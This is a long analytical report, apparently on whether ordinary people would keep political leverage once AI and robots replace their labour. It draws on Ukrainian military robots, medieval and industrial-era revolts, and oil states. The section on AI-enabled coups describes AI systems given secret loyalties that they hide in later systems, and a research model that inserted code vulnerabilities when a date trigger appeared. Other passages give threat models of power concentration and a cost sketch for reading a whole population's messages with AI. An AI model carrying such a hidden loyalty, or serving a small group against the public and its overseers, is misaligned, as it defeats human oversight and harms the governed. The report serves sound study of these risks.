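A common proposal for a world without jobs is for the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This could prevent poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it would also give the state economic leverage over the people it paid. English villagers in 1381 could hurt the government by hiding from the poll tax collectors. Refusing a state income wouldn't hurt the government, which could harm the people who live on that income by stopping the payments.

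### Soldiers

To replace a ruler's soldiers and police, machines would have to patrol streets, search houses and guard prisoners as well as win battles, and do it all without human operators who might refuse orders.

The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence of how far robots can replace soldiers. Ukraine is short of infantry, and *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a front line that machines increasingly hold. Ground robots carried out 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to defence ministry figures in *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky has asked the arms industry for at least 50,000 ground robots. *Україна хоче замінити третину піхоти роботами* (ForUA, 2026), a report on the plan, suggests robots could eventually take over up to a third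 of the infantry's functions at the front.

Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, reports that about 19 of every 20 robot tasks in one leading brigade, the 3rd Assault, are deliveries or evacuations, and only 2 per cent are combat. The brigade says robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations. The robots often break down or get blown up. In one case a soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, and the Russians destroyed six robots on their way to him before a seventh brought him back. Bidochko concludes that the fleet mainly takes over labour and does little to make the army deadlier.

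Armed robots have started to fight without soldiers beside them. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat landed a robot with a machine gun on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where it attacked targets. That autumn Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines without soldiers. Russian drones beat them back, but Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, expects the defeat to matter little because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of such robots.

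A soldier who steers a robot by remote control is away from the danger but can still refuse orders. He may be less likely to refuse, though. The Volynsky regiment mutinied in 1917 after shooting people at close range in a square, and an operator a hundred miles away would see much less. One operator can also control several machines, so a ruler needs fewer operators and can choose them for loyalty. Fully autonomous robots would need no operators at all.

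Ukraine may be a harder test for robots than a ruler's own capital would be. An unarmed crowd has no drones to destroy them and probably no equipment to jam their signals, so robots that fail against the Russian army might still be able to clear a square of protesters. But controlling a country takes years of policing, and an attack by 28 robots on a trench line is little evidence of how robots would search a block of flats.

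Governments have not agreed to ban autonomous weapons. A United Nations arms conference ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on them, because the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Even a treaty on weapons of war might not have covered a government's use of them against its own people.

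### Officials and AI-enabled coups

Modern governments rely on officials much as medieval rulers relied on village jurors and constables. Kulveit and colleagues note that laws take effect through the judgment of the people who apply them. They add that AI systems, if a government could control them, would not build up power of their own or resist out of conscience.

To replace officials, AI would have to assess taxes, decide cases, write rules and manage other AI systems without much checking. By late 2026 it could do a lot of the paperwork. But it does worse when people judge the work as a whole, which suggests that most offices would still need experienced staff to catch mistakes. Those staff could object or leak documents.

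Seizing a country has always taken cooperation. A plotter needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officers who at least don't interfere, and officials who take orders from the new government the next morning. Any of them can refuse or warn someone. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers what would happen once leaders no longer needed these people. An AI workforce that did their jobs obediently would let a handful of people, or even one, carry out a coup without anyone else's help.

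The first is AI loyal to one leader. A president might have military systems built to obey the president instead of the law, or the head of an AI company might replace its staff with systems that report only to him or her. This could be done openly. A head of state already commands the army, and the only change would be that the new soldiers never consider whether an order is legal.

The second risk factor is a secret loyalty. Somebody who controls the training of an AI system could make it serve him while it appears to serve everyone. Davidson told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that AI systems that do AI research could then hide the same loyalty in the next generation of systems they build, including those that run weapons and advise officials. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have built a crude version of a hidden instruction. Their model wrote secure computer code when it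 could see that the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. In 2025 Davidson thought existing models were not clever enough to keep a sophisticated secret from determined testers, but he expected later ones to be at least as good at it as human spies.

The third is exclusive access to the most capable systems. If AI speeds up AI research, a company with a small lead might soon be far ahead, and its leaders could hack, design weapons and plan with models that nobody else had. Davidson estimates that a leader who diverted one per cent of such a company's computing power could put the equivalent of a million brilliant people to work on a plot.

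More than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century, mostly outside mature democracies. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough because the plotters persuaded other units not to intervene. Persuading a whole army is harder in an established democracy, where most officers would expect the coup to fail. AI would not have to persuade anyone if it could fight the other units or disable their equipment.

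Egypt's sultans bought soldiers with no ties to the public but could not rid them of ambition. A perfectly obedient AI army would have neither ties to the public nor ambition. The coup argument depends entirely on that obedience. The study assumes that developers can make AI do what its operators want. If they can't, the leader may be no safer than the sultans were.

Davidson's remedies show that much depends on how an organisation introduces AI. He would have a company automate one team at a time, with people overseeing each team's work, so that no single person could command the whole system. Publishing risk assessments would also help, since more people would know what to look for. These measures would keep some of the human cooperation that automation would otherwise make unnecessary.

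### Secrecy and exit

People had to plan the march of 1381 and the mutiny of the Petrograd garrison in secret. Secrecy used to be fairly easy because watching people took labour. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff to watch 16 million people, and it still relied on a much larger number of informants.

AI can read messages for very little money. Suppose ten million people each send and receive 5,000 words a day, for a total of 50 billion words. If an analyst can read 100,000 words a day, reading everything would take half a million analysts. At an assumed price of one dollar per million words, a language model could do it for $50,000 a day. Models capable of this existed well before 2026, so the main limits now are the government's access to the messages, the number of false alarms and the police needed to act on the correct ones.

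In Granovetter's crowd of 100, the riot never starts if the one person willing to go first stays home. A ruler with good enough surveillance could look for that person and ignore the other 99. Kulveit and colleagues expect advanced states to go further and shut down unrest before it puts any real pressure on them.

Surveillance did not stop crowds from gathering in several Chinese cities in November 2022 to protest against Covid lockdowns. Police used phone-location data and facial recognition to trace protesters afterwards. The government lifted most of the restrictions within two weeks, though economic damage and the spread of the virus probably also contributed to that decision. People can still meet face to face and leave their phones at home, but cheap cameras and drones make that less useful.

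AI could make exit worthless as a means of pressure without stopping anyone from leaving. A runaway serf deprived his lord of a worker, and he could find somewhere to go because another landowner was short of workers. Under full automation, a ruler would lose nothing when someone left and might be glad to save the cost of feeding them, while other rulers would have no use for their labour. In the 2020s, exit still works for many people, particularly those with rare skills. An AI company that depends on a few hundred researchers has to worry about losing them to a competitor, at least until its models can do their jobs.

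### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues think that people could lose their influence without a coup or any other sudden event. They distinguish two ways people keep institutions working for them. People do it explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do it implicitly, because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so neither can neglect people too badly without harming itself. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

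In the United States, pay for work has stayed at around 60 per cent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. The economy is mostly people making things for other people. If AI does the work, the money goes to the owners of the AI, and perhaps eventually to uses that AI systems choose. Workers then have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what workers want. States would similarly stop depending on taxpayers and soldiers.

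In this account, advanced AI could also remove a limit on culture. An ideology that ruined its followers used to spread less easily because it needed living people to pass it on, but AI systems could keep it going without human followers.

Competition would drive all of this, even if nobody intended the result. A company that keeps human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that keeps people in command of its defences may fall behind a rival that lets machines decide. People could try to use one institution to restrain another, for example by asking the state to protect jobs. But the companies would be getting richer in the meantime and could spend the money lobbying against those protections.

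Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever and still hold elections, but the important decisions no longer depend on them. In the worse one, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. In either case there might eventually be no one in control left to overthrow, since the people nominally in charge could be relying on AI advice they cannot check. A coup, by contrast, leaves a particular person in command.

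The weakest step in the argument is from "institutions need people" to "institutions serve people because they need them". The second serfdom showed that being needed does not guarantee good treatment. Being needed may not always be necessary either, since democracies pay large pensions to people who have stopped working. But pensioners can vote, and workers have parents and expect to grow old, so pensions may depend on workers' leverage as well as pensioners' own. If nobody worked, everyone would have to rely on votes and goodwill, and no country has tried that.

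The gradual account also depends on automation continuing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. The argument would be incomplete if automation paused for a long time while people still did a third of the essential work.

### Was democracy a product of industry?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argued in 2021 that automation might end the conditions that allowed democracy to spread. He first points out that states have existed for about five thousand years and nearly all were dictatorships until the last two centuries. Two centuries is not long for a social trend, and some trends of that length have reversed, including democracy in ancient Greece. So even without considering AI, he concludes, we should not assume that democracy will last another thousand years.

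He then turns to a theory from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites resist democracy because they fear what voters will do to them, and accept it when they fear a revolt more. Landowners have a lot to fear from voters, who can divide an estate into farms knowing the crops will still grow. Factory owners have less to fear because a divided factory stops working. They also need skilled workers, so they benefit if taxes pay for schools. Industry brings people together in cities, where they can form crowds, and large armies give many of them weapons. Industrialisation therefore gives elites less to fear from voters and more to fear from revolt.

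Automation could reverse both effects. Strikes and draft resistance would no longer hurt anyone, and machines could put down protests. Elites would also have more to lose from elections. If most people lived on welfare and a few on investments, voters might demand that the government redistribute far more, which it could do without disrupting production. Schools and clinics for the majority would no longer make the owners richer. Garfinkel compares the present to a valley between industrialisation and widespread automation, where democracy happens to grow well. He would bet on a major decline in democracy, but emphasises that such theories are hard to confirm.

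A reader of his essay objected that the examples of reversed trends don't show how common reversals are. Christianity and Islam have lasted far longer than two centuries, and nobody has counted enough trends to say whether they usually last or reverse. The economic theory has exceptions too. India became a democracy while most of its people were farmers, and the Soviet Union industrialised without becoming one.

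Acemoglu and Robinson's theory also explains why elites grant democracy better than it explains why they keep it. Rich democracies have very rarely collapsed, and an automated country would probably be very rich. That is reassuring if wealth itself protects democracy, but not if democracy survived because the wealthy needed workers. Wealth and the need for workers rose together in industrial countries, so it is hard to tell from their history which one protected democracy.

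### Lords needed living peasants

Lords who defeated a peasant army usually spared many of the survivors, partly out of self-interest. German lords could not have collected dues from empty villages after the revolt of 1525, so even defeated peasants had something to bargain with.

Suppose a peasant family pays its lord 20 shillings a year. If he kills or expels them and takes two years to find another family, he loses 40 shillings. The family knows this, so they can refuse small demands and expect him to put up with it. Now suppose an automated estate grows the same crops without them, and the owner spends 5 shillings a year feeding them, which he would save by getting rid of them. He may still keep them out of kindness or because the law requires it, but they can no longer put pressure on him by threatening to stop work.

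Medieval lords depended on peasants for food, and although the lords controlled the land, the peasants knew how to farm it. Under full automation, people would depend on the controllers of advanced AI for food, power and money, and would supply nothing the controllers needed. They might not even be able to go back to farming if machines occupied the land.

The slave colonies are a partial precedent, because planters could replace the people they worked to death as long as slave ships kept arriving. In the late 1780s, French traders brought around 30,000 captives a year to Saint-Domingue, where deaths among the enslaved exceeded births. Planters treated enslaved people much worse than most medieval lords treated peasants. But they still needed a workforce, which gave the rebels of 1791 leverage that people under full automation would lack.

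Medieval history is too optimistic a guide to life under fully automated rulers. Peasants won many concessions, mild settlements and slow improvements because lords needed them alive and at work. That need limited lords even when they defeated a revolt. Fully automated rulers would not need their subjects' labor, so the people under them would lack this advantage.

People who lost that advantage would not necessarily be treated cruelly. Lords mistreated peasants largely to get work and rent out of them. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an employer has no reason to pay for guards when the worker's output is worth nothing to him. Controllers who needed no labour would have no reason to force anyone to work, and if they were rich enough, feeding everybody might cost them almost nothing. But that would be their choice, and people would have lost their main way of using work to influence it.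 The controllers might want the land or energy for something else.

### Partial automation

All this assumes that machines can do everything the rulers need. While people still do some of it, they can have far more leverage than their share of the work suggests. For example, the owners of a port with 1,000 dockers might automate 90 per cent of the work and keep 100 people to repair the cranes. If nothing moves without working cranes, those 100 can close the port as completely as the 1,000 could. They may even have more leverage than the 1,000 did, because the port now handles more cargo and the owners lose more each day of a strike.

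The 900 who lost their jobs are worse off unless the remaining 100 strike for their benefit. An owner can afford to pay 100 people very well and can watch them more closely. Partial automation thus leaves a lot of leverage, but fewer people may hold it. In late 2026, those people include the workers who make advanced chips, keep power stations running and maintain data centres, as well as the soldiers who operate drones. Whether ordinary people benefit depends on whether these people identify with them, as it did in Petrograd.

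Automation is also uneven. In the Ukrainian figures, robots are taking over deliveries much faster than fighting, and AI models have advanced faster at software than at repairing pumps. A ruler who replaced his clerks but not his police would still have to keep the police content, and therefore probably their families and neighbours too. To become independent of the population, he would have to replace every group whose refusal could bring him down, including the technicians who maintain the replacements.

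People might lose their bargaining power before automation is complete. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which machines take over the remaining human tasks within a fixed time. Wages rise at first, because people become more productive at the jobs they still do, but collapse before the last tasks are automated, as too many workers compete for too few tasks. In that model, rising pay would not mean that workers will keep their leverage. They would be in the best position to demand lasting legal protections while their pay was still high and the protections seemed least necessary.

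## What happened to people whose rulers no longer needed their work?

Every government so far has needed at least some of its population to work, but landowners and employers have often stopped needing particular groups of people. British landlords found that sheep or large farms paid better than small tenants, machines took over work that cloth finishers and farm labourers had done by hand, and some governments now get most of their revenue from oil. Those in power still needed soldiers, officials and some workers, and people who lost their livelihoods could often find other work or emigrate. Even so, the position of these people was closer to life under full automation than a serf's was.

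### Enclosure in England

In much of pre-industrial England, a lord owned the common land, but villagers had rights to graze animals, collect firewood and sometimes grow crops on it. Enclosure ended those rights and made the land private property, marked off by hedges and ditches. Wealthy landowners drove the process and usually ended up with most of the land (Williams, 2026, *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*).

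Some early enclosures also removed the tenants. Around 1500, when wool was profitable, a landlord could replace a village of ploughmen with sheep and a few shepherds. The crown objected because it still needed the men. Parliament complained in an act of 1489 that emptying villages weakened the country's defence, and later governments sent out commissions to find the landlords responsible. The crown therefore gave some protection to tenants whose lords no longer needed them, but it was weak because the local magistrates who enforced the law were often landlords themselves.

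In July 1549 a crowd in Norfolk came to pull down the fences of Robert Kett, a prosperous landowner. He agreed with their complaints, helped them remove the fences and became their leader. About 16,000 people camped outside Norwich, took the city and beat the first army the government sent. They wanted lords to stop grazing animals on the commons and to free the remaining serfs. In August a larger army, which included foreign mercenaries, killed perhaps 3,000 of the rebels. The government hanged Kett, and landowners continued to enclose land.

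Parliament took over enclosure in the eighteenth century and passed thousands of acts covering about a fifth of England. It measured consent by the value of the land people owned, so a few large owners could outweigh a village of small ones. In 1765 opponents at West Haddon in Northamptonshire advertised a football match in a newspaper. The players tore up and burned the new fences, but the enclosure went ahead. Opponents sometimes delayed an enclosure for years but seldom stopped one for good.

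Historians disagree about how much harm enclosure did. E. P. Thompson called it "class robbery". Williams agrees, but accepts that commoners were already desperately poor before enclosure, and that some communities consented in the hope of gains, which sometimes came. J. D. Chambers argued in 1953 that enclosed farms needed more labour, to plant hedges and tend new crops, and blamed the shortage of work on population growth instead. More recently, the economists Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer found that enclosed parishes had higher crop yields and more unequal landholding, so each side may be partly right.

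English workers eventually became much richer than any commoner had been. That was little help to a family that lost its grazing in 1780, because most workers' wages did not rise much until well into the nineteenth century.

Enclosure resembles the AI case because owners gained by taking away other people's means of supporting themselves, and did it legally, through a parliament that few of the losers could vote for. But farmers and factory owners wanted to hire the people who had lost their land, whereas under full automation employers would not need workers. Williams also compares enclosing a common to training AI on writing that people had shared freely. That comparison is about who owns the product, and would hold even if AI replaced no workers.

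### The Highland Clearances

Scottish Highland chiefs once had reason to keep many tenants, because their tenants fought for them in war. The British government took away the chiefs' private armies and courts after it defeated a Highland rebellion at Culloden in 1746. A chief then needed rent more than men, and sheep farmers from the south offered far more than the people already living in the glens did.

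The best-known evictions took place on the Sutherland estate, which removed roughly 6,000 to 10,000 people from the interior between 1807 and 1821. The estate's agents often burned roof timbers to keep families from returning. The estate offered the tenants plots on the coast that were deliberately too small to live on, so that they would have to take up fishing. The landlord wanted the tenants off the good land but still hoped to profit from their work.

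In the western islands, landlords treated their tenants differently as their need for labour changed. During the wars with France, they made large profits from kelp, seaweed that tenants gathered and burned to make alkali for soap and glass. Highland landlords therefore supported an act of 1803 that made emigration more expensive. After the wars, cheaper foreign alkali ruined the kelp trade, and many landlords began paying tenants to leave. Others used force. In 1851, after several years of potato blight, John Gordon of Cluny shipped more than 1,500 people from his islands to Canada, and his men dragged some of them on board.

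Landlords as a class thus went from trying to stop workers from leaving to paying to remove them once their work was worth little. As noted in the previous section, owners who need no labour have no reason to force anyone to work, but the Clearances show that they may still use force to get the land.

Early resistance achieved little. In 1792 people in Ross-shire rounded up about 6,000 sheep and began driving them out of the county, until soldiers arrived and arrested the leaders. Several later attempts to turn back eviction parties ended the same way.

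The Highlanders who remained did much better in the 1880s. Crofters, who rented small plots, stopped paying rent on several estates in Skye, and in 1882 a crowd fought about fifty policemen sent from Glasgow. The government later sent marines but also set up an inquiry. In 1884 Parliament gave many crofters the vote, and the next year they elected several MPs of their own. An act of 1886 gave crofters secure tenure and let a commission set fair rents. They did not get back the land their grandparents had lost, so the act was a concession in this report's terms.

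The crofters' success counts against Borretti's claim that a group with neither necessary work nor an effective threat of violence has no power. Their landlords could have managed without them, and the crofters could not have beaten the marines. Their power came from votes, sympathetic newspapers and the government's fear of a repeat of the much larger land war in Ireland. They also had some economic leverage, because they could withhold the rent their landlords wanted. People who depended on the controllers of advanced AI for an income would not have that leverage.

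As with enclosure, historians dispute how much of the suffering to blame on landlords. Popular histories describe a betrayal by the chiefs. T. M. Devine and Eric Richards put more weight on population growth and poor soil, which would have driven many people out anyway. Devine also points out that landowners in the Scottish Lowlands removed large numbers of small tenants with much less protest. Lowlanders lived closer to growing towns, where many found work.

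### The Luddites

The Luddites were textile workers in the English Midlands and North who broke machines, mostly in 1811 and 1812, in the name of an imaginary General Ludd. Griffin argues in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that they objected less to machinery itself than to how employers used it. When Nottinghamshire knitters attacked a hosier's house in November 1811, they destroyed his wide frames, which employers used to cut labour costs, and left the standard ones alone.

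In Yorkshire the machines were a more direct threat because they did the same job as the croppers, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy shears. Within two weeks of the attacks reaching Leeds, the croppers had destroyed most of the machines outside the largest mills or frightened the owners into stopping their use. But in April 1812 armed defenders drove croppers away from William Cartwright's mill and killed two of them. Croppers then murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall.

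The government made frame-breaking punishable by death and, according to EBSCO, sent about 13,000 troops. The Victorian Web records that three men were hanged at York in January 1813 for Horsfall's murder, and fourteen more a week later for the attack on Cartwright's mill and related offences. By then the main wave of attacks was over, partly because trade had improved.

The Nottinghamshire knitters won some pay increases, but employers soon reversed them, and the croppers lost their trade. Earlier machine-breakers had delayed new machines for longer. Griffin reports that riots in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 kept spinning jennies out of general use there until the late 1780s. After attacks in Wiltshire in 1802, most clothiers waited several years before installing finishing machines.

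### The Swing riots

Threshing, which separates grain from the husk, was the main winter work on English farms. Labourers beat the grain with a flail, and could earn up to half their winter income this way. A horse-powered threshing machine let each worker thresh about five times as much, and a water-powered one about ten times as much.

On 24 August 1830 about two dozen men broke a threshing machine near Elham in Kent. The magistrates gave the first offenders only four days in prison, and labourers elsewhere took this as approval. Over the next few months riots spread across much of southern and eastern England. Rioters burned barns and hayricks, sent threatening letters signed "Swing", and demanded higher wages and better poor relief. Some small farmers supported them, hoping to pay less in tithes.

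Historians had long blamed the riots on threshing machines, but also on a bad harvest, enclosure and a failing system of poor relief. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tried to isolate the effect of the machines. They searched sixty regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements mentioning them, added machines listed in agricultural surveys, and compared the results with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6 per cent of parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 per cent of those with one.

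That gap alone does not prove that machines caused riots. Farmers may have avoided buying them where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect, or something else may have encouraged both machines and unrest. So Caprettini and Voth compared parishes by soil type, which should have affected riots only through machine use. Early machines were worth using only on wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830–32, but they had been no calmer than other parishes before 1830.

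Caprettini and Voth estimate that one extra threshing machine led to between 6.4 and 6.6 more riots, using only the differences in machine use that soil explains. That is surprisingly high, since 86 per cent of parishes had no riots. It is probably so high because the machine counts come from newspaper advertisements, which missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised a machine in only 36 of them. If advertisements revealed about one in nine machines everywhere, 6.5 riots per advertised machine would mean about 0.7 per actual machine.

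The study is therefore better evidence that machines caused riots than of how many riots they caused. Its conclusion also depends on wheat-growing parishes having had no other reason to riot in 1830 in particular. The poor harvest might have been one, if it hurt labourers more there. The calm before 1830 makes a permanent difference between the parishes an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a temporary one.

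Labourers seem to have been less angry where they could leave for other work. In the half of parishes nearest a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the land, which left labourers with less to fall back on. Caprettini and Voth call these comparisons suggestive because they could not apply the soil method to them, but they fit Devine's account of the Lowlands, where people with somewhere to go also protested less.

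The authorities executed 19 of the Swing rioters and transported 505 to Van Diemen's Land, now Tasmania. Farmers who had raised wages in a panic soon cut them again. By 4 December 1830, labourers at West Chiltington in Sussex were already complaining of a broken agreement.

But the riots did set back the use of threshing machines. The agricultural historian Collins found that many farmers put their machines aside to placate the labourers or because their landlords ordered it. Griffin writes that in many districts the machines were not in general use again until the early 1840s, and considers this the riots' greatest success.

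Riots were only part of the reason for the delay. Collins links the faster spread of machines after 1835 to a growing need for labour on farms, and from 1850 to labourers leaving the countryside. Farmers mechanised when there were fewer unemployed men to anger. Even then they remembered the riots of 1830, and many at first used machines only for wheat and kept threshing barley with flails.

Farmers had good reasons to give way. Even with a machine to do the winter threshing, they needed the labourers for the August harvest. They also lived near the labourers, in buildings that burned easily. Giving up the machine cost them little, because they paid local taxes to support men without work. A company that earned most of its income from AI would lose far more by switching it off, and if machines could also do the rest of the work it needed, it would have no reason to stay on good terms with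 the people it had replaced.

The riots may also have helped the cause of parliamentary reform. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places close to the unrest were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831. The 1832 Reform Act gave the vote to many middle-class men but not to farm labourers. Two years later, the reformed Parliament made poor relief harsher.

### States that live on oil

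Governments with large oil revenues can spend without first collecting taxes. Political scientists call them rentier states because they live on "rents", or income from owning a resource. The "resource curse" is the theory that such wealth tends to leave countries poorer or less free than they would otherwise be.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies this theory to AI. It argues that governments and companies look after people because people bring in money and can threaten the powerful through votes or revolt. A government that taxes wages gains from good schools, roads and courts, because they help its citizens earn more. A government funded by oil needs only enough of these to get the oil to a port. If AI did the work, governments could rely on taxes from AI companies in the same way, and educating people would no longer pay.

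Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about three-quarters of Saudi Arabia's. A rich country that came to depend on company taxes as heavily as Saudi Arabia depends on oil would be showing signs of the curse. They expect AI to be worse than oil, because AI does not run out and could also replace the officials and soldiers whom oil states have to pay.

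Political scientists have argued for decades about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. But bad government may cause the dependence on oil, by preventing a country from developing other industries. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem by following each country over time, in some cases from 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their oil income grew.

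Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised their oil industries and took the profit for themselves. They found that oil did help autocrats stay in power after nationalisation. If Ross and Andersen are right, oil matters politically when the ruler controls the income, and the same might be true of AI.

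Rulers with similar oil income can treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor while the president's circle kept the money.

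Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers treated their people better because they faced a serious threat of revolt. A rebellion in the province of Dhofar lasted until the mid-1970s, and the sultan responded by building roads and clinics as well as sending soldiers. Omanis could win better treatment without being profitable to their rulers, as long as they were dangerous. Drago and Laine answer that a ruler who gives way out of fear can take the benefits back later, and that AI surveillance and drones could remove the fear.

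Qatar comes nearer to the future that optimists hope for. Its citizens make up only about a tenth of the population and pay no income tax, and most of those with jobs work for the state. Foreigners do nearly all the other work. The citizens are rich, though they cannot vote their ruler out. The country depends on the foreigners' work, but they have far fewer rights, and employers can replace them from abroad. So people can live well without doing essential work, and those who do it may gain no power from it. But Qatar's ruling family shares its wealth with only a few hundred thousand citizens, and many of its officials and officers come from among them.

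### Norway

Norway is the usual counterexample to the resource curse. Oil companies made the first big discovery in its waters in 1969, and it has remained one of the world's most democratic countries. It saves much of its oil revenue in a public fund, which was worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, when Drago and Laine wrote.

They reply that Norway had a stable democracy, honest officials and a critical press before it found oil, a combination few countries have. They cite research by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not.

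If institutions protect people when they exist before the money arrives, countries that are already democratic when AI income arrives might follow Norway. Venezuela is a warning against relying on that. It held competitive elections from 1958 and depended largely on oil, and its democracy lasted about four decades before Hugo Chávez and his successor dismantled it. But Venezuela was exporting oil long before it became a democracy, so its democratic institutions did not come before the money.

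Norway is also a milder test than advanced AI would be. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of the government's revenue, and most of the rest comes from people and businesses outside the oil industry. Norwegians kept their jobs, and the state still needed their taxes and skills, so it has never been able to ignore a general strike. Norway shows that a democracy can handle a windfall well while it still depends on its people's work.

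Even governments that depend much more heavily on oil need the people who produce it. In the autumn of 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike against the shah, and by the end of the year they had cut production from nearly six million barrels a day to a small fraction of that. They were a tiny part of the population, but the government depended on the oil they pumped, so they had the same kind of leverage as the repair crew at the automated port.

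## What could still unseat those who control advanced AI?

Many rulers have fallen without a strike or a peasant army. Rivals deposed them, their own guards murdered them, or the public voted them out. Machines that did all the work and fighting would not obviously protect the controllers of advanced AI from these threats. But the strong claim is about what the population could do, so one controller overthrowing another would not refute it, even if everyone were better off afterwards.

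### Resistance that comes early

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks people would fight back long before machines could do everything. In *Why do we need social singularity?* he criticises two scenarios of gradual decline, one by Kulveit and colleagues and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Both describe feedback between the economy, politics and culture that makes matters worse, such as lobbying by companies that AI has made rich, but Jedlička finds almost nothing in either that would counteract the decline. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolution, but they expect AI-equipped security forces to contain it.

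The Luddites and the Swing rioters give Jedlička reason to expect a struggle, and he sees early signs of one. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Other opponents have gone on hunger strike or tried to sabotage AI models by feeding them bad data. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than farm labourers were in 1830.

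Jedlička mainly argues that people's expectations about AI could change what happens. A sound bank can fail if enough depositors believe it will, because they all withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless could stop or redirect it before it is capable of doing so, so predicting this loss of power might help prevent it. He calls this a "social singularity", to distinguish it from the technological singularity, the hypothetical moment when AI suddenly surpasses human abilities.

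People have little to complain about while employers still need them, so they would have to use their leverage before the harm they expect from AI arrives. The English rebels of 1381 were reacting to a tax that collectors were already demanding, but opponents of AI would have to persuade people to take risks over something that had not happened yet.

Jedlička accepts that the resisters could lose. People whose incomes depend on AI could form a bloc to defend it, and a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades. He adds in a footnote that a superintelligent AI might foresee unrest, or even steer it. He also expects resistance to differ between countries. For example, the Chinese Communist Party controls public debate much more tightly than European governments do. If protest slows AI only in countries that allow protest, a government that suppresses it could take the lead.

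Even if Jedlička is right about all of this, the strong claim could still be true. He gives reasons why people might never come to depend on the controllers of advanced AI, but the strong claim concerns people who already do, and his reasons don't show that those people could escape.

Early resistance could still produce lasting safeguards, such as laws that divide control of the machines among several bodies. The population could do this for itself if it acted in time, and AI might help. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that AI lets autocrats repress people faster and on a larger scale, but also helps activists organise and makes official corruption harder to hide. This help would be most useful while people could still withhold their labour, because after full automation even a well-organised crowd might have nothing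 to bargain with.

### Rival controllers

The controllers might also be too divided to rule unchallenged. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent. The author posts on LessWrong as nonplus, and the research group Forethought carried the estimates in its newsletter in November 2026.

That figure assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The author guessed how likely various details were, ran those guesses through a simple model, and combined the results with gut estimates. The ranges are wide, so "perhaps a quarter" is a fair reading of 23 per cent. If there is only an even chance that both assumptions hold, the danger is about 12 per cent, plus whatever risk remains if they don't both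 hold.

The other 77 per cent also includes undemocratic outcomes. For example, a ruling party with a central committee of 200 could control the future and still fall outside the definition. The estimate is about how few people might gain control, not whether anyone could remove them.

Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and an elected leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8 per cent, roughly a third of the total risk. According to nonplus, this is mainly because the company's home government would probably notice the threat and could step in.

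This check could weaken if one company's lead in capability grew very quickly. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that the top AI companies have been within a few months of each other, but that a few months could matter much more once AI speeds up AI research. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its rival. If capability doubles every year, its systems are about 1.2 times as capable as the rival's. If capability doubles every half month, they are 64 times as capable, because three months contain six doublings. The police and the army might then have to rely on that company to protect them from its own AI.

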